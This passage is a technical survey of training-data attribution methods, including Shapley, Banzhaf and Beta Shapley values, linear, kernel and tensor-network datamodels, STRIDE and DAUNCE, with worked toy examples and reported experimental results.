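The binomial coefficient counts the subsets of each size, so dividing by it keeps the sizes with the most subsets from dominating. Calculating the values exactly would require training a model on every subset, or $2^n$ models. Ghorbani and Zou instead put the examples in a random order, add them to the training set one at a time, retrain after each addition, and credit each example with the change in score. They repeat this with new orders and average the credits. Each example is equally likely to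 land in any position, so all subset sizes count equally. In the three-example case, A's credit is 0.8 when it comes before B and 0 when it comes after, so its value is 0.4. B's value is also 0.4, and C's is 0.2.

To save time, Ghorbani and Zou stop retraining once the score is close to that of the full training set, and give the remaining examples in that order zero credit. Even so, Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the estimates usually need about $n$ random orders to converge. Each order takes up to $n$ training runs, so 1,000 examples could require a million runs. Nearest-neighbour classifiers are an exception, because an exact formula gives their Shapley values without retraining.

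**Data Banzhaf**, from Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, gives every subset the same weight:

$$\phi_i^{\text{Banzhaf}} = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus z_i}\left[U(S\cup z_i)-U(S)\right].$$

Most subsets of a large dataset contain close to half of it, so in practice this is an average over half-size subsets. It can be estimated by subset averaging at a rate of 0.5. The analyst trains the model many times, including each example independently with probability 0.5, then subtracts the average score of the runs without an example from the average score of the runs with it. Half of the subsets that exclude A also exclude B, so A and B again have values of 0.4, and C has 0.2. Feldman and Zhang remark that their scores would be closely related to Shapley values at $m = n/2$, but the average they describe, over uniformly random subsets, is the Banzhaf value.

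Lin and colleagues' **average marginal effects** include both the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value. Each run draws an inclusion rate $p$ from a distribution that the analyst chooses, then includes each example with probability $p$. If $p$ is always 0.5, the result is the Banzhaf value. If $p$ is uniform between 0 and 1, all subset sizes are equally likely and the result is the Shapley value. This explains why the two agree in the three-example case. A's average effect at inclusion rate $p$ is $0.8(1-p)$. Its Shapley value is the average of this expression over all $p$, which equals its Banzhaf value at $p = 0.5$ because the expression is a straight line in $p$.

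When $p$ varies, the analyst can no longer estimate the effect of $z_i$ by subtracting the plain average over runs that exclude it from the plain average over runs that include it. With $p$ uniform, the runs that include $z_i$ use two thirds of the data on average and the runs that exclude it use one third, so the difference would also include the benefit of a training set twice as large. Lin and colleagues correct for this by weighting an inclusion by $1/p$ and an exclusion by $1/(1-p)$, and they estimate all the effects together by regression on the inclusion masks. These weights grow without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, respectively, so versions that keep $p$ away from 0 and 1 only approximate the Shapley value.

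At any fixed $p$, by contrast, the presence of $z_i$ is independent of which other examples are present, so the plain difference works. This advantage also holds for the weighted Banzhaf values, which *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) describes as generalising the Banzhaf value from $p = 0.5$ to other rates. Wang and Jia's statement that the Banzhaf value is the only semivalue with this advantage is therefore too strong.

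**Beta Shapley**, from Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, draws $p$ from a beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two adjustable parameters. In their notation, Beta(1,1) is the ordinary Shapley value, a larger first parameter puts more weight on small subsets, and a larger second parameter puts more on large ones. In the three-example case, the choice of parameters is enough to reverse the ranking:

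| Method | Subsets with most weight | A and B, each | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | all other examples | 0 | 0.2 |
| Fixed rate, $p=0.9$ | about 90% of the data | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Beta(1,4) | large | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Fixed rate, $p=0.7$ | about 70% of the data | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| Data Shapley | all sizes equally | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Data Banzhaf | all subsets equally | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Beta(4,1) | small | 0.64 | 0.2 |

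Shapley and Banzhaf values differ when there are more than two copies. With $c$ copies, each has a Shapley value of $0.8/c$ and a Banzhaf value of $0.8/2^{c-1}$. For five copies, these are 0.16 and 0.05.

### Shapley's fairness axioms

Ghorbani and Zou wanted to work out how to compensate people for their data. They argue that a fair valuation should meet three conditions. An example that never changes the score should receive nothing. Two examples that always make the same contribution should receive the same amount. And if the overall score is a sum of scores on separate test points, an example's value should be the sum of its values for those points. The third condition lets an analyst move between an example's value for one query and its value for a whole test set.

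They state incorrectly that these conditions lead to the Shapley formula, up to a constant, and that leave-one-out violates them. As Kwon and Zou explain, every semivalue satisfies the three conditions, and leave-one-out is a semivalue. The Shapley value is singled out by a fourth axiom, efficiency, which requires the values to add up to the total gain from having the data. In the three-example case, the Shapley values add up to 1.0, the full gain, but the leave-one-out values add up to only 0.2 and would leave most of the reward undistributed.

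The case for Shapley values is therefore strongest when there is a fixed sum to divide. Kwon and Zou object that the efficiency axiom is irrelevant to most work in machine learning, which often needs only a ranking. They note that multiplying every value by a positive constant breaks the axiom but leaves the ranking unchanged.

Even for payments, the axioms allow an owner to earn more by submitting duplicates. Suppose A and B belong to different people, who receive 0.4 each. If A's owner submits a second copy, each of the three copies has a Shapley value of 0.27, and A's owner collects 0.53. Under the Banzhaf value, each copy is worth 0.2, so A's owner still gets 0.4.

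Diehl and Wilson (2025) raise a broader objection in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*. The axioms guarantee fairness once $U$ is fixed, but the analyst must decide what $U$ means for training sets that nobody would use. For example, they consider a linear regression on 1,000 records with 100 input variables. Ordinary least squares has no unique solution with fewer than 100 records, so for those subsets the analyst might switch to a regularised regression or treat them as no better than no data. Both choices are defensible and neither affects the model in use, yet they can give the records different values. A biased analyst could search for a choice that favours a particular group of contributors.

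How much this matters depends on the weighting. The Shapley value puts about 10 per cent of its weight on subsets with fewer than 100 of the 1,000 records, and Beta(4,1) puts about a third there. The share is practically zero for the Banzhaf value and exactly zero for leave-one-out.

### Noise and the case for Banzhaf

The evidence on noise, however, favours small subsets over large ones. Kwon and Zou flipped 10 per cent of the labels in datasets of 200 examples and compared the marginal contributions of mislabelled and correctly labelled examples at each subset size. The two groups differed clearly in small subsets, but beyond about 150 examples their confidence bands overlapped in all four datasets shown. They conclude that small subsets should count for more. This is sensible for finding bad labels but less obviously right for explaining a prediction, because a model trained on a tenth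 of the data may depend on its examples in ways that the full model does not.

Wang and Jia argue for equal weights because they make the ranking more robust to randomness in training. They define a safety margin as the smallest total disturbance to the scores $U(S)$ that could reverse the order of two examples, when the undisturbed scores separate them by at least $\tau$ on average at every subset size. The margin is $\tau$ for leave-one-out, less than $(n-1)\tau$ for Shapley, and $2^{n/2-1}\tau$ for Banzhaf, which they prove is the highest of any semivalue. With 20 examples, the margins are $\tau$, less than $19\tau$, and $512\tau$. Banzhaf has the highest margin because a disturbance does the most damage where the weights are largest, and Banzhaf weights every subset equally.

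The exponential advantage is less dramatic than it looks, because the total disturbance is the square root of the sum of squares over all $2^n$ subsets. Noise of size $\epsilon$ on every subset therefore has a total of $2^{n/2}\epsilon$, and the Banzhaf order is safe from it as long as $\epsilon$ stays below half of $\tau$. This is still a strong guarantee, because it covers noise that an adversary chose to do the most harm. Noise from random seeds is usually less damaging.

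In an experiment on CIFAR-10, Wang and Jia computed values five times, changing only the training seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf. These figures do not include the error from drawing different subsets.

A stable ranking can still be a poor one, so they also tested how well the values detect mislabelled examples on 13 datasets. They flipped 10 per cent of the labels and flagged the 10 per cent of examples with the lowest values. Random guessing would score about 0.10 on the F1 measure of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Banzhaf scored 0.22, Shapley 0.15 and leave-one-out 0.09. Banzhaf came first on 6 of the 13 datasets, Beta(4,1) on 3 and Shapley on 3, including one on credit fraud where Shapley scored 0.65 and Banzhaf 0.47. No weighting was best on every dataset, but Banzhaf values are the safer default for noisy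 neural networks, particularly since they need far fewer runs than Shapley values.

### Groups of examples

In principle the same models can also measure the effect of a group, by comparing runs that contained all of it with runs that contained none. The trouble is that such runs soon become rare. With independent inclusion at rate $p$, a subset contains all $g$ members of a group with probability $p^g$ and omits them all with probability $(1-p)^g$. Out of 4,000 runs, the expected numbers are:

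| Group size | All present, $p=0.7$ | All absent, $p=0.7$ | All present, $p=0.5$ (same for all absent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,960 | 360 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 672 | 10 | 125 |
| 10 | 113 | 0.02 | 4 |
| 20 | 3 | practically 0 | 0.004 |

If each run trains on a random 70% of the examples, probably no run will leave out all ten members of a given group. Lowering the share to 50% helps, but the number of runs required still doubles with each additional member.

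Summing the individual scores avoids the shortage of runs, but the sum is often wrong. Adding both A and B to the training set always raises the model's score by 0.8, but their individual scores sum to 0.48 at $p = 0.7$ and 0.16 at $p = 0.9$. At $p = 0.5$ they sum to 0.8, because the Banzhaf values of any two examples add up to the value of the pair treated as a single unit. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* notes that no other value of this kind has this property, called 2-efficiency. It does not extend to larger groups. Three copies have Banzhaf values of 0.2 each, for a total of 0.6, although together they are still worth 0.8.

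If the analyst knows the groups in advance, the simplest solution is to include or exclude each one as a whole. Ghorbani and Zou did this with patient records from 22 health centres in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, treating each centre as one player. The Nottingham centre had a markedly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor in the whole population, but Nottingham patients with and without a diagnosis did not differ significantly in age, which Ghorbani and Zou suggest may be why the centre's records made the model worse. Grouping by centre leaves only 22 values to estimate, each likely to be much larger than the effect of one patient. The method cannot find an influential group made up of some patients from several centres, because every training run includes or excludes all of a centre's patients together.

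## Predicting outputs from which examples were included

Subset averaging rarely has enough suitable runs to measure the effect of a whole group. An alternative is to fit a function to the existing runs and use it to predict the outcomes of others. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) calls such a function a datamodel. It takes the inclusion mask, a list of ones and zeros that records which examples a run used, and predicts what the trained model would do on the query. It does not use the content of the examples.

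### Fitting a linear datamodel

As in subset averaging, the analyst trains models on random subsets, and records each run's mask $x$ and its output $y$ on the query. After setting some of these pairs aside for tuning and testing, the analyst fits a regression to the rest. A linear datamodel has an intercept and one coefficient per training example:

$$g(x) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^n \theta_i x_i .$$

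With $m$ runs, the coefficients are those that minimise

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m \left(y_k - g(x_k)\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^n |\theta_i| .$$

The first part is ordinary least squares, and the second is the lasso penalty, which penalizes the size of every coefficient and sets many of them to exactly zero. The analyst picks $\lambda$ for each query by checking predictions on the tuning runs. The coefficient $\theta_i$ is the score of $z_i$, because it is the predicted change in output when $z_i$ is added to the training set. Each new query requires a new regression but can reuse the same training runs.

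Ilyas and colleagues set $y$ to the margin, the classifier's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any other class. Recording only whether the answer was right would discard the classifier's confidence, and least squares is badly suited to yes-or-no outcomes.

They trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, and 150,000 on random halves of 21,404 satellite images. Fast training code made this possible. A CIFAR-10 network took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight could train about 40,000 a day and finish all 300,000 in just over a week.

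To test the CIFAR-10 datamodels, Ilyas and colleagues drew new half-size subsets, trained 100 networks on each to average out the effect of the random seed, and compared the average margins with the datamodels' predictions. The correlation was above 0.99. That figure pools many test images, so some of the agreement must come from some images being easier than others, but there was a strong linear relationship for individual images too.

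Without the penalty, 300,000 runs gave worse predictions on new subsets than 10,000 runs with a well-chosen $\lambda$. With six runs per coefficient, least squares had a unique solution, but each of the 50,000 coefficients had some sampling error, and these errors accumulated in every prediction. By the usual formula for least squares, they would raise the squared prediction error by about a fifth of the noise variance.

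### What the coefficients measure

Suppose that each example enters each run independently with probability $p$. The inclusion of $z_i$ is then uncorrelated with the inclusion of every other example, and without a penalty, the best coefficient for $z_i$ depends only on $x_i$ and the output:

$$\theta_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_i)} = \frac{p(1-p)\left(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x_i=1]-\mathbb{E}[y\mid x_i=0]\right)}{p(1-p)} = \mathbb{E}[y\mid x_i=1]-\mathbb{E}[y\mid x_i=0].$$

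Subset averaging estimates this difference. Lin and colleagues use the same covariance argument for their average marginal effects. In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) prove the result for linear datamodels at any inclusion rate. Ilyas and colleagues had already proved it, up to a scale factor, for subsets of exactly half the data.

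With unlimited runs, an unpenalised linear datamodel therefore gives the same scores as subset averaging, including the same dependence on subset size. Regression makes better use of limited runs. The effects of all the other examples add noise to a difference between averages, but a regression with enough runs estimates those effects too and so removes them from the noise.

The lasso also assumes that most examples have no effect on the query. Saunshi and colleagues show that, with unlimited runs, it moves each coefficient towards zero by $\lambda/(2p(1-p))$ and sets any coefficient smaller than that to zero. At $p = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, an effect of 0.05 shrinks to 0.03 and an effect of 0.015 becomes zero. The remaining examples keep their order, but their scores understate the size of their effects.

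Sparsity is most useful when there are fewer runs than examples. With 1,000 runs and 50,000 examples, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit every run perfectly, so least squares does not give a unique solution. The lasso favours the solution whose coefficients have the smallest total absolute size. Lin and colleagues show that if only $k$ of the $n$ examples have an effect, the number of runs needed is on the order of $k\log n$. For 50 influential examples among 50,000, $k\log n$ is about 540, and doubling the dataset adds only 35. The actual number of runs needed is some constant multiple of $k\log n$.

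Lin and colleagues expect sparsity to hold when someone has corrupted a small part of the data, and for unusual queries that depend on a few rare examples. Sparsity is a less natural assumption for ordinary queries, such as Ilyas and colleagues' example of a plane against a blue sky. When the training set has many such photographs, a datamodel fitted to large subsets may give each one hardly any weight, although their total effect is large. As with duplicates, fitting to smaller subsets gives each photograph a larger share of the joint effect.

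### Predicting the removal of chosen groups

New random halves of the data are an easy test of a linear datamodel because they resemble the subsets used to fit it. An analyst explaining a prediction, however, usually removes high-scoring examples from the full training set. The datamodel predicts the effect of this removal by adding up the coefficients of the removed examples.

Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 training images at a time, choosing them by datamodel coefficient, influence function, TracIn score or similarity to the query. Predicted and actual changes in margin had a rank correlation of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on the satellite images. High correlations are easier to reach when removals of very different sizes are combined, as they are here, because removing 1,280 images usually changes the margin more than removing 10.

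Stronger evidence comes from a second experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues used the datamodel to look for the smallest set of training images whose removal would make the classifier get a given test image wrong. They did this for 300 CIFAR-10 test images, and retraining without the chosen sets confirmed the error for more than 90 per cent of them. Removing fewer than 40 of the 50,000 training images was enough for a fifth of the test images, whereas the best competing method needed to remove more than 600 to reach the same fraction.

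### The missing product of A and B

Coefficients that add up well for many images can still fail badly for duplicates. In the three-example case, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be 1 when A, B and C are in the training set and 0 when they are not. The model's score is

$$0.8(a+b-ab) + 0.2c,$$

and at an inclusion rate of 0.7 the best linear fit is

$$0.392 + 0.24a + 0.24b + 0.2c.$$

With C present, the two compare as follows:

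| Duplicates in the training set | Share of runs | True score | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 49% | 1.0 | 1.072 |
| one | 42% | 1.0 | 0.832 |
| neither | 9% | 0.2 | 0.592 |

When both duplicates are removed, the linear datamodel predicts a fall of 0.48, the same as the sum of their subset-average scores, but the true fall is 0.8. More runs would not help, since these are already the best possible linear coefficients. The prediction is worst when both duplicates are missing because few runs exclude both, so least squares gives those runs little weight.

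Changing the inclusion rate only shifts the error to a different prediction. At a rate of 0.5, the datamodel correctly predicts the effect of removing both A and B, but it also predicts that removing A alone would lower the output by 0.4, when it would have no effect. A linear function with equal coefficients for A and B always predicts that removing both has exactly twice the effect of removing one.

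The missing term is $-0.8ab$. If the analyst adds a column for the product of $a$ and $b$ to the regression, the fit recovers the true formula at any inclusion rate between 0 and 1. The coefficient of $a$ becomes 0.8, the effect of adding A when B is absent. When B is present, the product term cancels this effect.

Saunshi and colleagues prove that the squared error of the best linear datamodel is always the sum of such interactions over all pairs, triples and larger groups. Here the error is exactly $-0.8(a-0.7)(b-0.7)$, which accounts for 46 per cent of the variance in the score between runs. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, derive an approximate formula for how interactions affect the linear coefficients. Apart from a correction that is zero here, each coefficient is the example's effect at the full training set minus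 $1-p$ times the sum of its interactions with the other examples. For A this gives $0 - 0.3\times(-0.8) = 0.24$.

### Why margins add up better than probabilities

A linear fit can do badly on just three examples, so its success on deep networks needs explaining. Saunshi and colleagues attribute part of that success to using the margin as the output. A linear fit to whether the classifier is right can fail badly. For example, 101 training images might resemble the query, and the classifier might get the query right exactly when more than half of them are in the training set. At an inclusion rate of 0.7, adding or removing one image matters only if exactly 50 of the other 100 are present, which happens about 13 times in a million. The 101 coefficients then add up to roughly 0.001, so the fit predicts almost no effect from removing all 101 images, although doing so changes the classifier's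 answer from right to wrong. Saunshi and colleagues show that in cases like this the underestimate can grow exponentially with the size of the group.

Suppose instead that the probability of the right answer rises along an S-shaped curve, the logistic function, as more of the related images are present. The probability levels off near 1, so removing one image from a nearly full set barely changes it. The log-odds, however, rise in a straight line with the number of related images, so the effects of single images on them add up exactly. The margin that Ilyas and colleagues used is closely related to these log-odds. This is a good reason to prefer margins to probabilities, but it assumes the logistic shape, so it cannot show that the margins of real networks are linear.

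Saunshi and colleagues also estimated the size of the interactions without fitting a datamodel, by training pairs of models on overlapping subsets and measuring how the agreement between their outputs changed with the overlap. Interactions among more examples fade faster as the overlap shrinks, so the shape of the curve separates them from linear effects. The number of models required does not depend on the size of the dataset. Among 1,000 test examples, almost half had an interaction share below 0.1, and the linear fit seemed best for queries that the models got confidently right or confidently wrong. At least part of that pattern comes from how the share is defined. It is a fraction of the mean squared margin, which includes the average margin, so a query with a large average margin will have a low share even when linear effects explain little of the variation between runs.

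### Polynomial and kernel datamodels

Adding a product column for each pair is easy with three examples, but 50,000 examples have about 1.25 billion pairs. Studies of interactions therefore usually use groups of data as the units, such as the training data for one task or all the examples covering one fact. A mask then records which groups a run used. The resulting scores apply to groups and do not distinguish between the examples within a group.

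A polynomial datamodel of degree d includes a product term for every combination of up to d groups. With 24 groups, degree two gives 300 coefficients besides the intercept, and degree three gives 2,324. The analyst can keep all the terms and shrink their coefficients, or search for a small number of terms that fit well.

A kernel datamodel has no list of terms. In the version that Zhang and colleagues propose, the prediction for a new mask is a weighted sum over the $m$ runs already observed:

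$$g(x) = \sum_{k=1}^m \theta_k\, e^{-\gamma\, d(x,x_k)},$$

where $d(x,x_k)$ is the number of groups on which the two masks differ. Runs with similar masks count for more, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly their weight falls as the masks diverge. The analyst can score a group by comparing the predictions for masks with and without it.

Zhang and colleagues found that kernel datamodels had lower error than linear ones in four settings. The error fell from 4.4 to 1.0 on CIFAR-10, from 4.6 to 1.5 on modular arithmetic, from 0.8 to 0.4 for examples placed in a language model's prompt, and from 0.2 to 0.1 in reinforcement learning with several objectives. It fell most where the linear fit was worst. In a separate classification experiment where effects were nearly additive, linear scores already correlated at 0.98 with leave-one-out retraining, which left little room for improvement.

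Fitting a kernel datamodel requires only masks and outcomes, so it can work with any learner. The fast procedure that Zhang and colleagues recommend avoids retraining by estimating each outcome from the gradients of one pretrained model, so it no longer treats the model as a black box. Across the four settings, the approximation had an average relative error of 0.4 to 2.4 per cent.

### Tensor network datamodels

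Interactions often have a simple structure that a long list of products obscures. The score in the three-example case can also be written as

$$(0.8+0.2c) \;-\; 0.8(1-a)(1-b),$$

which is the sum of two products. With ten duplicates instead of two, the second product has ten factors, one per duplicate, but there are still only two products. Multiplying everything out would produce over a thousand terms, including one that involves all ten duplicates. A polynomial datamodel of degree three would leave out most of them.

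Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, build datamodels from a small number of products. Each product has one factor per group, with one value if the group is present and another if it is absent. The number of products is the rank. A datamodel of rank 4 for 24 groups has 192 adjustable numbers, compared with almost 17 million possible subsets, and can still represent an interaction among all 24 groups. This is the CP version, named after a standard way of factorising tensors, which are tables with many dimensions. A second version, the tensor train, replaces the factors with small matrices and multiplies them along a chain. This version works best when related groups are adjacent. In both versions, the analyst fits the numbers to observed runs by least squares and chooses the rank using runs held back from the fit.

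Heidari and colleagues tested the idea on a task built to contain strong interactions. A small transformer learned to do three additions in a row, wrapping around at 31. For example, a question might start from 2 and add 4, then 7, then 3, to reach 16. Data present in every run taught one of the three steps. Removable groups taught the other two, with three interchangeable groups for each step, so a run needed at least one group from each set of three. There were 24 groups in all. The outcome was the average log-probability of the correct final answer.

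They trained a transformer from scratch on each of 1,024 random subsets of the groups, 0.006 per cent of all possible subsets, and tested the predictions on 256 others. The table gives the normalised squared error for fits to 512 and 1,024 subsets. The last column gives the error of the 1,024-subset fits in predicting what happens when all the groups that teach one step are removed together.

| Datamodel | 512 subsets | 1,024 subsets | Joint removal |
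|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Degree two | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Degree three, all terms | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Degree three, selected terms | 0.635 | 0.271 | 6.29 |
| Kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Tensor network, CP | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor network, tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

Doubling the number of runs barely helped the linear datamodel, because its error comes from missing terms, not noise. With 1,024 subsets, the tensor train had 89 per cent less error than the linear datamodel. Both tensor networks did better with 512 subsets than any other datamodel did with 1,024.

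Accuracy on random halves of the data is weak evidence that a nonlinear datamodel can predict the effect of a removal from the full set. The degree-three datamodel with selected terms was much better than the linear one on random subsets, but more than twice as bad on joint removals. A typical random subset held about 12 of the 24 groups, so it contained only about 220 of the 2,024 possible triples. The full set contains all 2,024, and small errors in their coefficients can add up to a large error in the prediction.

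Heidari and colleagues designed the task around interchangeable and complementary groups, which low rank captures well, so we should expect smaller gains elsewhere. They also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on different selections of facts about sport and music. The share of variance explained on unseen subsets, $R^2$, rose from 0.579 for a linear datamodel to 0.668 for a single CP datamodel and 0.734 for an average of several. A degree-two datamodel reached only 0.565. The single CP datamodel improved on the linear one by 0.089, about the same as the standard deviation of its results across 15 splits of the data (0.084), so the improvement is plausible but not large relative to the noise.

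Results were mixed for a classifier fine-tuned on news articles. With 128 observed subsets, the tensor train estimated Shapley values slightly better than the other datamodels, with a median relative error of 0.329 against 0.356 for the linear one. Over the full range of budgets, polynomial and kernel datamodels did better. Assuming low rank helps when groups of data substitute for or complement one another in a simple pattern, but an analyst may not know in advance whether they do.

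### STRIDE and sparse recovery

Fitting any of these datamodels by retraining takes one run per subset, which is too much compute when each run pretrains a large language model. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sparse regression but replaces the training runs with small adjustments to a trained model.

The regression is almost the same as for a linear datamodel. Let $M$ be a table with one row per subset and one column per example, with a 1 where the subset contains the example. Let $y$ list the query's responses to the subsets, and let $w$ be the unknown scores. STRIDE uses the lasso to look for scores that are mostly zero and satisfy $y \approx Mw$. This is a problem in compressive sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse signal from few measurements.

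Dagli and colleagues put each example into the same number of randomly chosen subsets, so that any small set of examples tends to be spread over many different subsets and leaves a distinctive pattern in the responses. If that condition holds and only $k$ of the $n$ examples have an effect, a known theorem guarantees exact recovery from on the order of $k\log(n/k)$ subsets. Their largest setting had 11.4 million examples and 1,000 subsets. With 50 influential examples, $k\log(n/k)$ is about 617. But the theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified and assumes that the responses are exact and additive, and checking the condition on the subsets required too much computation at that scale.

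To obtain the responses, STRIDE learns a "steering operator" for each subset. The operator takes the model's activations (the numbers that one of its internal layers produces for an input) and uses them to shift the model's raw scores for each possible next token. The model itself stays frozen. STRIDE trains each operator to improve predictions on its subset while leaving predictions on other examples unchanged. A further penalty pushes the responses towards an additive pattern. For a new query, STRIDE applies each operator in turn and records how much it lowers the loss.

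Here the method needs more than black-box access. The analyst must be able to read a neural network's activations and raw output scores, so the method would not work on a decision tree or on a commercial model that returns only text. Dagli and colleagues describe the operators as fitted to the results of actual retraining, but the training objective they give involves no retrained models. An operator measures how the query responds when the finished model moves towards a subset of its training data. This is a different quantity from the effect of training without that subset, and whether the two agree is an empirical question.

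STRIDE was the most accurate method in a comparison on four language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. Its LDS was between 0.158 and 0.179, while LoGRA's was between 0.113 and 0.127. AirRep, which scores examples by comparing learned representations of text, had an LDS between 0.141 and 0.159 on the three smaller models. STRIDE took about ten hours on one graphics processor for the largest model. But an LDS below 0.2 means its scores predict only a small part of how the outputs of retrained models differ. On a smaller model fine-tuned on four instruction and safety datasets, STRIDE came first on two and AirRep on the other two.

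## Scoring examples from loss changes in fine-tuned copies

STRIDE requires access to a model's activations, which commercial interfaces rarely provide. Some of these interfaces do accept data for fine-tuning, and *DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this to score training examples. It fine-tunes many copies of a model on random subsets of its training data and records the loss of every example in every copy. An example scores highly if its loss tends to rise and fall with the query's loss across the copies.

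### Losses that vary together

The analyst starts from the trained model and chooses a number of copies, $K$. Each copy trains briefly on its own random subset. The analyst then runs it on all the training examples and queries. The score is the covariance between two lists of losses:

$$\mathrm{score}(z_i,z_q)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(L(z_i;\theta_k)-\bar L_i\right)\left(L(z_q;\theta_k)-\bar L_q\right),$$

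where $\theta_k$ stands for the parameters of copy $k$, and $\bar L_i$ and $\bar L_q$ are averages over the copies. Suppose that four copies give these losses:

| Copy | Query | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The covariance with the query is 0.023 for example 1 and 0.003 for example 2, so example 1 ranks first. Dividing each covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses gives a correlation, which is 0.99 for example 1 and 0.32 for example 2. This keeps an example with an unusually variable loss from ranking near the top for every query. Pan and colleagues got slightly better results with correlations and used them in their experiments.

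Like DAUNCE, subset averaging trains on random subsets, but it compares the query's loss with a record of which runs included the example. DAUNCE instead uses the example's own loss, which also changes when similar examples are in the subset. Two identical examples have the same loss in every copy, so, as with TracIn, both can score highly even if removing either one would have no effect.

Every method in this section would give a document that the model never trained on the same score as an identical document in the training set. The analyst therefore has to know beforehand what the training data contained.

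### Why the covariance approximates an influence function

In the original version of DAUNCE, each copy trains on an objective with an added random term. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters of the trained model and $g_i$ the gradient of the loss on $z_i$ at $\theta_0$. Copy $k$ minimises the average, over its subset, of

$$L(z_i;\theta)-2\xi_i\,g_i^\top(\theta-\theta_0),$$

where each $\xi_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. At the starting point, the gradient of this expression is $(1-2\xi_i)g_i$, which averages to zero. Each copy therefore moves away from $\theta_0$ in a random direction, with no overall drift.

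Pan and colleagues set the subsampling aside for the derivation and approximate the loss around $\theta_0$ by a quadratic with Hessian $H$. The parameters of copy $k$ then shift by

$$\theta_k-\theta_0\approx H^{-1}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n(2\xi_i-1)\,g_i.$$

To first order, this changes the loss on any example by the dot product of the shift and that example's gradient. The covariance of two losses is therefore $g_q^\top C g_i$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the shifts. The numbers $2\xi_i-1$ have a variance of one third, so

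$$C\approx\frac{1}{3n}\,H^{-1}FH^{-1},\qquad F=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g_ig_i^\top.$$

When the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model's probabilities match those in the data, $F$ is approximately equal to $H$. One of the inverses then cancels, which leaves $\frac{1}{3n}g_q^\top H^{-1}g_i$. This is a third of the influence-function estimate, with the same sign. (Pan and colleagues' proof takes the variance to be 1 and so lacks the factor of a third, which makes no difference to a ranking.)

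Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, reach a covariance with fewer assumptions. They consider a probability distribution over parameters in which a lower training loss means a higher probability, and they give each example a weight $\beta_i$ in that loss. Differentiating the expected loss on the query with respect to the weight gives

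$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[L(z_q;\theta)]}{\partial\beta_i}=-\mathrm{Cov}\left(L(z_i;\theta),\,L(z_q;\theta)\right).$$

This identity is exact under mild conditions and doesn't require an invertible Hessian. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, giving $z_i$ more weight lowers the expected loss on the query.

Kreer and colleagues sample parameters near their trained values instead of fine-tuning separate copies. Each step follows the gradient on a small batch, pulls the parameters back towards the trained model and adds random noise. They record the losses along the way. They report that the resulting scores predict the results of retraining about as well as the best influence-function approximations. The method needs less computation for a small number of queries because it avoids the heavy work of approximating the Hessian in advance. Its main weakness is that the samples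 may not cover the intended distribution in a neural network. Users must also choose the strength of the pull, which changes the quantity that the score estimates.

Kreer and colleagues call their method model-agnostic because it works with any differentiable architecture. It still computes gradients, so it does not work through an interface that hides the model's parameters.

### Dropping the gradient term

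An outsider cannot compute $g_i$ and so cannot include the random term. The black-box version of DAUNCE therefore trains each copy on its random subset with only the ordinary loss. To justify this, Pan and colleagues measured the random term's gradient during training and found it small compared with that of the ordinary loss. They argue that it should be especially small when $\theta_0$ is close to an optimum.

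That is only a partial justification, because the random term is what produces the variation between copies in their derivation. The random subsets offer a better one. If $\theta_0$ minimises the full training loss, the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero, but those in a random subset usually do not. Training on the subset therefore also moves the parameters in a random direction. If each subset contains a share $r$ of the data, the same calculation gives a covariance of about

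$$\frac{1-r}{r\,n}\,g_q^\top H^{-1}g_i.$$

At $r=0.3$ this is 2.3 times the influence-function estimate, so the ranking is again the same.

Both calculations assume that each copy trains to the minimum of its own objective, but in practice the copies stop much earlier. After a few steps, a copy has hardly moved in the directions where the loss is flat, which are the directions an influence function weights most. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how closely a short fine-tuning run approximates an influence function.

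### Results on CIFAR-10 and open language models

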